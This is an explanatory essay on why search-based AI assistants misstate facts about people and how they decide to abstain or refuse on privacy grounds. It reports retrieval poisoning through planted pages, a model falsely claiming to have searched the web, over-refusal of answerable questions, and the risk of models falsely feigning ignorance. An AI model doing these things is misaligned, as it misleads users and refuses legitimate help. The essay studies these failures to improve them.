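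False pages can do far more harm when somebody relies on a search to check a stranger's story. In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged Daejon Love with fraud. They allege that he met women through dating apps while posing as a San Francisco 49ers player or a wealthy property investor, and that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women for investments that didn't exist (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026).

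Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up. Court papers quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) say that, because of Love's own social media posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the league and the team both told investigators he had never worked for them. So people who checked Love's story with Google or a chatbot sometimes got the same false story back.

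Love seems to have understood the value of this. The Los Angeles Times' *How an alleged fake 49ers wideout wooed women and took $1.3 million* (2026) describes an Instagram story in which he showed an AI Overview calling him a 49ers wide receiver and added, "That's not me, that's Google." The screenshot alone is weak evidence, because prosecutors also allege that he used phone apps to fake bank balances. The court papers are better evidence that real searches gave such answers, though they give no rate beyond "occasionally". CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due to start on 15 December.

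A false website can also describe people who don't exist. Techdirt's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) reprints an account by ProPublica, whose reporters were investigating a Texas businessman. They found a website for one of his companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, that described more than 850 employees and a team of senior executives. The company is legally registered, but everything on the site appears to be fictional. AI Overviews nevertheless described the business as real and as a recent winner of an industry award.

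ProPublica's reporters found no trace of three of the executives anywhere else. None of the company's Texas phone numbers worked, and they were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Somebody had made the site the same year with an AI website builder. Its purpose is still unknown, and it may have been a test that went online by mistake rather than a planted source, but the result would have been the same for a user who asked about the company.

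### Stale pages and stale memories

An answer can also be false because the information is out of date. A typical example is the council page that still lists Calloway as chair of the planning committee. A model's parametric memory also goes stale once training ends.

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about the news for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes an answer in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members instead of 32. Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 news article, so checking the claim against its source would not have caught the error. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died, although the page it cited correctly named Leo XIV. The model had found the right information but apparently answered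 from memory anyway. Comparing the answer with the cited page would have caught this mistake.

RNZ (2025) reports that Copilot and Gemini also named Francis when Dutch broadcasters asked them. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* adds that assistants still described Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. These jobs are among the most heavily covered in the world. When a councillor leaves a committee, there may be no news report, and her page stays out of date until someone at the council edits it.

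Abstention training misses outdated facts, much as it misses mix-ups between people with the same name, because a model that learned who the pope was while Francis held the office stays just as confident in that answer after his death.

The killing of the US activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025 is a less clear example. A day later, Perplexity's account on X replied to a post about him by claiming that he was "still alive", according to the AI Incident Database and The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Outdated training data could explain this, but so could old web pages or the contradictory posts that follow any shooting. A JNS columnist asked a chatbot for examples of fake news about the killing, and it denied that Kirk had been assassinated. When the columnist supplied the date, it apologised and agreed. The initial error looks like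 the result of a training cutoff, but the chatbot's agreement isn't reassuring, because a model that accepts a true correction may also accept a false one.

Repeating an overturned conviction would do more damage than giving an outdated job title. Well-documented chatbot errors of this kind are hard to find, but one could easily happen. Suppose a court quashed the solicitor's fraud conviction in 2014, and 30 news reports cover her trial but only one covers the appeal. Five reports picked at random would all miss the appeal 84% of the time (26/31). An answer based on those five could wrongly call her a convicted fraudster while correctly citing accurate reports of the 2011 trial from reputable newspapers.

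### Jokes without their context

Readers recognise satire largely from its context, such as the site's name, a comedian's byline or an absurd headline nearby. A retrieval system may give the model only a short passage that matches the question, and if that passage makes a straight-faced claim about a named person, it can look just like a news report.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) documents a case in which Gemini presented satire as news. On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini quoted a lewd joke about Musk's right arm from a comedy segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". It also changed the wording of a quotation from the segment and linked to an unrelated video from The Telegraph.

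The instruction to use Radio France's sources may have made the error more likely by narrowing the search to one publisher, but Gemini could still have replied that it had found only a comic item. The assistants in the study declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions.

Jokes quoted in ordinary reporting can also end up in a model's answers. eDiscovery Today traces an odd Gemini answer to a Glamour article in which Ariana Grande reportedly joked to Lady Gaga, who is seven years older, "Oh my God, you're two days older than me!"

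Making systems quicker to treat reports as satire would risk having them reject true ones. Futurism describes how, after Kirk's death, Grok first said that he was fine, then said that he had died, and then reversed itself and called the reports "satirical". Systems can't rely on a page's own label either. Some chatbots had noted that Germain's hot-dog ranking might be a joke, but they seemed to treat it more seriously for a while after he added a line denying that it was satire.

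### Documents that disagree

Sometimes a search returns both a false page and an accurate one. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. They took 500 questions about shared names from AmbigDocs and collected web passages supporting one to three correct answers to each. Then they added up to two irrelevant passages and up to two false ones, made by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one. In their example, the passages give Michael Jordan's year of birth as 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor and, falsely, 1998. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no false one.

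The researchers compared the usual method of putting every passage into one prompt with a debate between copies of the model. Each debating copy answers from a single passage, and a separate copy summarises the answers and explains which seem reliable. The debating copies can then revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The table shows the share of correct answers on the new test, RAMDocs, and on the part of an older test, FaithEval, in which the documents conflict but each question has one right answer.

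| Test and model | No documents | All in one prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| FaithEval, Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| RAMDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini did worse with documents than without any. Debate helped every model, but on RAMDocs the best score was still barely a third. In a separate experiment with Llama, each question had two right answers and one honest passage supporting each. Adding one to three false passages lowered the single-prompt method's score by 46%. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better.

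A model can also leave out a correct answer when none of the passages are false. When one correct answer had a single supporting passage and another had up to three, the single-prompt method's score fell by as much as 8%, and the model tended to drop the answer with less support. A person with only one accurate page about them can therefore be left out of an answer.

The debate depends on disagreement between passages, and every RAMDocs question comes with at least one accurate passage. If the only page that mentions the councillor's finances reports a made-up bankruptcy, no other passage will contradict it.

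A model can also compare a page with its own memory. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the model three numbers with each question. The first measures how closely the retrieved text matches the question's topic, the second how far their facts agree, and the third how likely the model is to know the answer already. On a test built from Wikidata facts, this raised the F1 score for detecting conflicts, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, from 71.2 with plain prompting to 84.3 out of 100. When the researchers added 30% distracting material, accuracy fell by 7.2 points instead of 18.4.

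When the score for existing knowledge was below 0.3, the model replaced its own answer with the retrieved one about 42% of the time, compared with only 4% when the score was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues turn this into a rule that the model should rely on its memory when the score is above 0.7 and otherwise examine the page.

That rule would protect famous people from hoaxes, but it would also make stale answers worse. A model trained before April 2025 would score high on the question of who is pope, so under the rule it would ignore a page that correctly names Leo XIV. Its score on questions about the councillor would usually be low, because it has no memory of her to compare with a planted page.

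The paper's abstract reports that the method cut the rate at which misleading pages override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. But the detailed results for the smaller Llama model show 61.9% with the method and 19.5% with plain prompting, on a measure where lower is supposed to be better. The measure may be printed the wrong way round. Until this is cleared up, the result is poor evidence that the method protects against false pages.

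### What the defences cost

Ranking pages by the reputation of their publisher would probably have kept out Germain's personal website and the fictional oil company. It wouldn't have stopped the Radio France joke or the outdated council page, because both publishers are reputable.

After Germain's test, Google extended its spam policies to cover manipulation of AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026). Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why these policies are difficult to enforce at the source. There are signs of progress against lists in which companies rank themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that AI Overviews now cite such lists less, and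 that 83% of the AI answers that do cite one leave out the company that wrote it.

Product searches usually return plenty of other pages to choose from, but searches for obscure people often don't. In its reply to ProPublica about the fictional company, Google said that for uncommon search terms "there might not be high quality information published". A strict reputation rule would also remove honest pages. The only record of the councillor's repair café might be a volunteer's newsletter, which, like a planted page, has few readers and links.

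Dates help most with stale sources. Sorting by date would put the report of the solicitor's successful appeal above the 30 reports of her trial. But planted pages tend to be new, so a preference for recent pages can favour them. Germain's page was less than a day old when chatbots began to repeat it. A cut-off by age would also exclude the only genuine page about somebody if it dated from 2009. It makes more sense to use dates for facts that change, such as a job, than for fixed ones, such as a birthplace. Even then, many pages show no date, or only the date of the site's last redesign.

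Requiring a second page looks like the most robust defence, but it works only if the pages are independent. Suppose each page is wrong about a yes-or-no fact with probability *e*, and the second page simply copies the first with probability *c*. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,[\,c+(1-c)(1-e)\,]}{(1-e)\,[\,c+(1-c)(1-e)\,]+e\,[\,c+(1-c)\,e\,]} .$$

If each page has a 10% chance of being wrong (*e* = 10%), two independent pages that agree are right 98.8% of the time. That falls to 94% if the second page has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first, and to 90%, the same as for one page, if it is certainly a copy. Two pages planted by the same person are in effect a page and its copy, so the second adds no evidence.

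Websites also copy false claims without any such plan. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* describes an article that Jon Goodey published about a Google update that never took place. AI Overviews repeated the claim as fact, and several websites then published their own articles about the update, some with invented technical details. A system that judged the claim by how many pages repeated it would have found more support as these articles appeared.

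It is better to check a claim with whoever would have to know whether it is true. The 49ers publish a list of their players, so Love's absence from it is strong evidence against his story, however many social media posts support it. No such list exists for most facts about private individuals.

A two-page rule also removes more true claims than the other defences do when a person has little coverage. In the earlier example, the council's page and the newspaper article together support six claims about Calloway. If the only claim they share is that she is a councillor, the rule removes the false claim that she chairs the planning committee, but also four true ones: her party, the date she joined the council, the school where she taught and the repair café. If the council's page were the only source, the rule would remove every claim.

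Naming the source in the sentence lets a model keep those claims while showing how much support they have. "The council's website lists her as chair of the planning committee" is true even after she gives up the post. "Love describes himself on Instagram as a 49ers player" would have told a suspicious woman much more than simply stating that he played for the team. A link alone is less useful because, as Germain points out, people seldom click on links.

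The wording has to describe the source accurately, however. Gemini named Radio France, which only made a comedian's joke seem more credible. "According to the company's website" would have made the fictional oil executives sound more official. And no wording makes it fair to repeat an anonymous page's claim that a councillor went bankrupt, because readers will remember the accusation. Attribution is a reasonable standard for a job title or a repair café, but for an accusation, a system should require independent confirmation and omit the claim if it finds none. This will sometimes exclude a true report that appears on only one page.

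## What should a system do when search finds too little about the person?

Suppose a user asks, "Who does Owen Tarrant, the planning officer in Harnsey, work for, and where was he born?" (Tarrant is invented too.) The council's website lists him as staff, and a local news report mentions that he has lived in the town since 2011. Both pages are accurate, current and about the right man, but neither gives his birthplace. If a system says he was born in Harnsey and cites the news report, it has still fabricated his birthplace.

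Insufficient context is retrieved text that lacks the information needed to answer the question. A system that receives it still has to determine when to abstain.

### Relevant but not sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give the idea an exact definition. For a question *Q* and retrieved text *C*,

$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C .$$

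In their example, a text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Inconclusive or self-contradictory text is also insufficient.

The definition doesn't require *A′* to be true, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. But a planted page giving Tarrant a false birthplace would also count as sufficient.

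The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label questions, giving it instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, many of which included closely related text that didn't answer the question.

### Documents make models readier to answer

Joren and colleagues then compared how often three models abstained with and without retrieved documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
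|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents also let the models answer more questions correctly. Worryingly, though, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any added text makes a model more confident. Questions with insufficient documents may also be harder than average, which could explain part of the increase.

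Later tests support this less strongly. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, assumed something false or left out a necessary detail. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the reported average rate at which models correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average falls only from about 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi K2 did slightly better with search.

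More recent models can also abstain only slightly more often when the right answer is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice science questions without retrieval. When it replaced the right option with a wrong one, abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points. It rose by about 11 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, the only two models with a statistically significant change. Astra declined 63% of the questions even when the right answer was among the options.

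Some models also decline when the documents contain the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured this over-refusal at 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.5% for GPT-5, so an instruction to be more careful could help one model and make another much less useful.

### When to withhold an answer

The simplest safeguard is to abstain whenever the context is insufficient. On the general questions that Joren and colleagues used, this would have removed many correct answers, because models were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. Sometimes they remembered the missing fact, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. Neither is likely for Tarrant's birthplace, so abstaining would probably remove far fewer correct answers about obscure people.

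Their alternative combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. A simple statistical model estimates the chance of an error as

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 c + w_2 s)}} ,$$

where *c* is the confidence, *s* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and *b*, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are numbers fitted to past answers. The system withholds an answer if this estimate is above a chosen threshold.

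Considering whether the search results were sufficient, as well as the model's confidence, raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one test when it answered about 70% of the questions. There was no gain for Gemma on a harder test, where the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero. In the same study, models fine-tuned on examples with "I don't know" as the answer still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

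### Learning to decline from documents

An earlier method, Trust-Align, had more success with training. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*. They counted a question as answerable if the documents supported at least one claim in the reference answer. For unanswerable examples, they chose documents that resembled the useful ones but didn't help, much like the news report about Tarrant.

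They then built about 19,000 preference pairs and trained the models on them with direct preference optimisation. When the documents lacked the information needed to answer, the better reply was a refusal and the worse one was an answer. When the documents were adequate, the better reply gave the supported claims with citations, and the worse one contained an error such as a bad citation or an unnecessary refusal.

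The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Of these, 610 could be answered from the documents and 338 could not. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model after training | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 65% |

The gap between the columns is 31–33 points for every model, so the models differed mainly in how often they declined and hardly at all in how well they told the two kinds of question apart. Refusal examples were essential, though. When Song and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training data, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B answered everything.

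### Agents that decide when to stop searching

Trust-Align gives the model a fixed set of documents, but a search agent chooses its own searches and decides when to stop, so it also has to judge whether another search would help. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) studies how to train such an agent to abstain. The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and questions that require combining facts from several articles.

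Some of their agents first learned by imitating 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Others went straight to reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal *r*.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no refusals | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0% |
| Imitation only, 20% refusals | 51.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Imitation, then *r* = 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
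| Imitation, then *r* = 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Imitation, then adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Imitation, then adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |
| No imitation, *r* = 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No imitation, *r* = 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| No imitation, adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |

Adding refusals to the imitation examples had a limited effect. The agent declined 10.9% of questions when refusals made up 10% of the examples, 13.1% when they made up 20%, and 10.7% when they made up 30%.

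A fixed reward for declining, *r*, was harder to control. At *r* = 0.05, declining should earn more reward on average than answering only when the agent has less than a 5% chance of being right, yet the agent without imitation training stopped answering almost entirely. This is probably because, as in closed-book training, dividing by the group's standard deviation lets even a tiny reward affect training as much as a large one. Agents that had first learned to search by imitation kept answering, even at *r* = 0.8.

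The adaptive method, AWA-RL, sets a separate refusal reward for each question. The researchers first estimate the probability *p* that an ordinary agent answers it correctly, treating anything below 5% as 5%. The basic reward for declining is then

$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma} .$$

They call γ the "courage" factor, although smaller values make the agent bolder. For a question the agent gets right half the time, declining earns 0.5 with γ = 1 and 0.13 with γ = 0.2. If *p* stays accurate, answering earns more than declining when the chance of being right is above 50% with γ = 1, or above about 25% with γ = 0.2. The method also compares how often the agent declines with how often it should, given these estimates. The reward falls towards −1 if the agent declines too often and rises towards 1 if it declines too rarely.

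With γ = 0.2, the imitation-trained agent gave 2.3 points fewer correct answers than with *r* = 0 and 15.7 points fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement unless wrong answers do very little harm. The agent also gave 4.1 points more correct answers than the one with a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same error rate. The advantage over a fixed reward is smaller for more cautious agents. At γ = 1, AWA-RL gave 2.0 points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.6, but also 1.8 points more wrong ones.

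The study provides less evidence about people like Tarrant, because before reinforcement learning the researchers removed every question the agent always got wrong. That would exclude a question about a birthplace that no page gives. They also warn that agents trained this way may decline to answer more often on topics outside the mainstream, where models tend to know less.

An independent test in November was less encouraging. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) removed the passages containing the answer from the same Wikipedia collection. The released AWA-RL agent never explicitly declined to answer. It guessed wrongly 26.8% of the time, and in 59.6% of cases it was still requesting another search when it reached the limit of four. The limit may have put it at a disadvantage, because it had trained with up to 20 turns. But it also declined at most 1.1% of ordinary questions in their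 tests, compared with 19.2% for γ = 0.2 in the AWA-RL paper.

Training that rewarded only correct answers cut Qwen2.5 7B's abstention on these questions from 47% to 3–14%. When asked which nickname the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred as a child, an agent trained that way invented one. The researchers' own agent, EchoSpec, tried three different searches, found no support for an answer and abstained.

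However, EchoSpec wasn't very selective overall. Its Qwen version declined 37.6% of questions after the researchers removed the evidence and 27.8% when the evidence was still there, though some refusals in the second case were reasonable because the agent hadn't found the evidence. The Llama version did better, declining 52.5% and 25.0%.

### An order for the choices

No study here tests a complete procedure for questions about people, but the results suggest a sensible order. For the question about Tarrant, it would work like this:

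1. Answer from memory only if the model reliably recalls the particular fact and the fact is unlikely to have changed. Tarrant's name is unfamiliar and people change jobs, so the system searches.
2. Search for his name, job and town, check that each page is about him, and compare it with each part of the question. The council's page supports his employer. Nothing supports his birthplace.
3. Search again for the missing part, using new details. The system could try "grew up", his school or an earlier employer from his staff profile.
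4. Ask the user if their answer could settle the matter. A former employer would help if the search found two Owen Tarrants, but here the system knows which man the user means and is missing a fact that the user is asking for.
5. Give the supported part and name the gap: "Harnsey council's website lists Owen Tarrant as a planning officer there. I couldn't find where he was born."
6. Abstain completely if no part of the answer has support.

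The second search should target what is missing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that does this. For example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search returns nothing about allergies, so a checking model detects the gap and triggers a search for "rashes", which returns the missing information. If the system had stopped after the first search, the doctor could have assumed that the patient had no allergies.

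More searches also create more chances to find a wrong answer. If no page gives Tarrant's birthplace, any birthplace another search finds will be false or someone else's. If the system has a 5% chance of accepting such a page on each search, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 23% after five searches and 40% after ten. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in o4-mini. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

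A system therefore needs a stopping rule. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) has a maximum number of rounds, then abstains if important parts of the question still lack support, new results are mostly unhelpful and the searches keep revealing the same gaps. If the problem is a blocked page, the grading rules in *AgentHeal* (2026) accept abstention only if the agent couldn't have reached an acceptable copy or alternative. They count asking the user as correct when only the user can unblock the page.

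Partial answers need different training and scoring from whole refusals. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of partly covered questions, points out that Joren's sufficiency labels are binary. Under such a label, the missing birthplace makes the whole context insufficient, so a strict system would also withhold Tarrant's employer. Trust-Align would count the same question as answerable because the documents support one claim. The safest approach is to judge each part of the question separately, so that the system gives the employer and abstains on the birthplace.

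### "I found nothing" and "there is nothing"

If a search finds no misconduct by Tarrant, a reader can easily take that as proof that there was none, since there may really be none to find. Nobody would read "I couldn't find his birthplace" that way, because everyone has a birthplace.

How much an empty search shows depends on how likely it was to find a record if there had been misconduct. If *m* is the chance of misconduct before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then

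$$P(\text{misconduct} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)} .$$

Suppose *m* is 2%. For a national politician whom many reporters follow, *d* might be 95%, and an empty search lowers the chance of misconduct to 0.1%. For a planning officer like Tarrant, *d* might be 10%, and the chance falls only to 1.8%. So "I found no record of misconduct" is strong evidence about the politician but almost none about Tarrant. A complete official register would be much more informative than a web search, provided it covers the right place, period and kind of offence.

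Saying that no record was found can also make an innocent person look suspicious. If a user asks only where Tarrant works and the system adds that it found no record of misconduct, the user may wonder why it checked. An employer who reads "There is no record of his degree" could unfairly reject a job applicant whose university doesn't publish its graduates' names.

Retrieved pages give models little help with this distinction. As Xie and colleagues point out, documents mostly record what people know, and nobody publishes a page stating that Owen Tarrant's birthplace is unknown. The six models they examined abstained 89–99% of the time when the retrieved documents all indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer. Adding artificial documents about what isn't known raised abstention by only 3.6 points on average. Instructions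 and examples in the prompt raised it by 10–13 points but lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

If a user does ask about misconduct, the system should say where it looked and what those sources would normally show, so that the reply neither clears the person nor implies wrongdoing. For Tarrant, it could say, "I searched the council's website and the local newspaper and found no reports of disciplinary action, but neither would necessarily publish one."

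A user who reads "I found nothing" needs to know whether the search came back empty, returned pages about someone else or never ran. The system should take these details from its search log, because a model's own account may be wrong. In one part of the tests in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro generated false claims of having searched the web about 40% of the time. In *RefusalBench* (2025), even leading models also identified the right reason for refusing less than half the time when they had several documents.

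## When is a refusal about privacy rather than ignorance?

A system makes a privacy refusal when it declines to state something about a person because disclosing it would be wrong, whether or not the system knows it. For example, a search that fails to find Owen Tarrant's birthplace may still turn up his home address, perhaps on an old petition, and the system may decline to give the address on privacy grounds. Abstention instead depends on what the system knows. An answer can be known or unknown, and proper or improper to disclose, so there are four possible cases.

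| Question about Tarrant | Known? | Proper to state? | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs him? | Yes | Yes | "Harnsey council, according to its website." |
| When did he start there? | No | Yes | "I don't know. The council's website doesn't give a date." |
| Where does he live? | Yes | No | "I don't give out people's home addresses. You can write to him at the council." |
| Has he had treatment for depression? | No | No | "I don't answer questions about private individuals' health, whether or not there is anything to find." |

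Whether a model should help with a request involving personal information can depend on the person and the purpose. Voters may have good reason to ask about a president's health, and helping Tarrant format a letter that contains his own address does no harm.

### What each reply gives away

Answering "I don't know" to the question about Tarrant's address would be false. The user could also reply "then look it up", and the system would have to disclose the address or find another excuse. For the question about depression, "I don't know" would be true but would hide the real reason for declining, which is privacy. The system should still decline even if it came across his medical records.

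"I can't share that" is honest about the reason, but it can suggest that there is a secret. How strongly it does so depends on when the system uses it. Let *s* be the share of people for whom the system has a record of such treatment, *r*<sub>1</sub> how often it refuses to answer about them, and *r*<sub>0</sub> how often it refuses about everybody else. Then

$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{s\,r_1}{s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0} .$$

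Suppose the chance of a record, *s*, is 5%. If the system refuses whenever it has a record and otherwise replies "I don't know", every refusal reveals a record. If it also refuses in 10% of the other cases, a refusal still raises the chance of a record from 5% to 34%. A refusal reveals nothing only if the system refuses equally often for everyone, so it has to decide whether to refuse based on the question, before it checks its memory or search results.

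US government agencies have long given replies that don't reveal whether a record exists. In the 1970s, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, and lawyers still call such a reply a Glomar response. A user who asks about somebody with nothing to hide gets no reassurance from this kind of reply, so it suits questions about health or sexuality better than questions about misconduct in office, where a system should describe what it searched and what it found.

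### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, forbids them to share private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". In the October 2025 edition, this is a root rule, which neither users nor outside developers can switch off. For public figures, models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. A user who asks for the Toronto mayor's phone number should get the office number, and refusing to give it also breaks the rules. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the recommended reply is that the model can't provide private contact information for individuals. Because this reply refers only to a type of information, the model can refuse without pretending not to know the number or implying that it has it.

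Where the information comes from also matters. If a user uploads an alumni directory, the model may turn it into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that reformatting adds little risk when the user already has the data.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same order of authority. However, the stated purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and less on physical harm, which Mowshowitz considers a change for the worse.

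Some of the new examples concern what users have confided to ChatGPT, not public facts. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a pregnant user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, and the message should mention only dietary restrictions. In another, a friend of the user has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT writes an invitation to ramen and mini-golf for his birthday without mentioning his sobriety. Both messages are true and don't hint at a secret, but this works only because nobody has asked a direct question.

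Honesty is one of the five values, and under the revised Spec, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An earlier edition already had a "Do not lie" rule, which the A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* quotes as also covering "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Every privacy refusal deliberately withholds something, so honesty and privacy can conflict. Unlike a false "I don't know", an open refusal at least lets the user know that the answer is incomplete. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

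Anthropic's approach has changed more. According to an archived notice from Anthropic, the company trained earlier Claude models to compare possible responses against written principles, with special protection for people who aren't public figures. One principle was to choose the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". "I don't know who that is" fully satisfies this principle whether or not it is true, so the principle on its own could reward models for falsely claiming ignorance.

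Anthropic's current constitution for its general-access Claude models relies mainly on judgement, and it treats privacy as one of many values for Claude to weigh against others, such as access to information. It also sets a strict standard of honesty. Claude may decline to share something, and need not always give a reason, but should not lie about it. A separate usage policy restricts what customers may do. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces a clause against collecting or soliciting private information without permission, with "non-public contact details, health data" among its examples.

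OpenAI's approach is more predictable in cases that resemble its examples, while Anthropic's should adapt better to unforeseen cases. Neither approach settles who counts as a public figure, and OpenAI's privacy rule includes no test for it. Calloway and Tarrant are both borderline. She holds elected office in a small town, and he is a council employee whose decisions affect his neighbours. It is even harder to classify someone who was in the news for one week ten years ago.

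### Public facts that add up to a private one

Search makes these rules harder to apply, because a system can combine pages that are each harmless. For example, a man with depression might mention in an anonymous forum post that he works in Harnsey's planning department and belongs to the town's running club. The council's website lists Tarrant among 12 planning staff, and race results list him among the club's 80 members. If Harnsey has 20,000 adults and working in planning is unrelated to joining the club, the expected number of other planning staff in the club is 11 × 79/20,000, or about 0.04. The post is therefore very likely his, and a system that combines the three pages has revealed a medical fact that none of them states about him.

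*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of linking with images and documents. The researchers created 40 synthetic people and asked more than 50 models to judge, for example, whether two pictures showed the same person, or to use a face to find a location and then an identity. About 60% of widely used models could make such links, with accuracy of up to 80%, and prompts that asked for explicit reasoning could increase the leakage. The researchers deliberately left out leaks from text alone. Their results therefore show that models can assemble profiles, but not how often a search assistant does so for real people.

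OpenAI's examples include a request for the email addresses, home addresses and financial details of everyone at a company called Acme. In the worst reply, the model collects names from LinkedIn, guesses email addresses until one doesn't bounce and looks up homes on a property map. A user could get much the same result from a series of smaller requests that each look innocent. A system that checks only the latest question will miss this, so it also has to consider what its answers reveal when combined.

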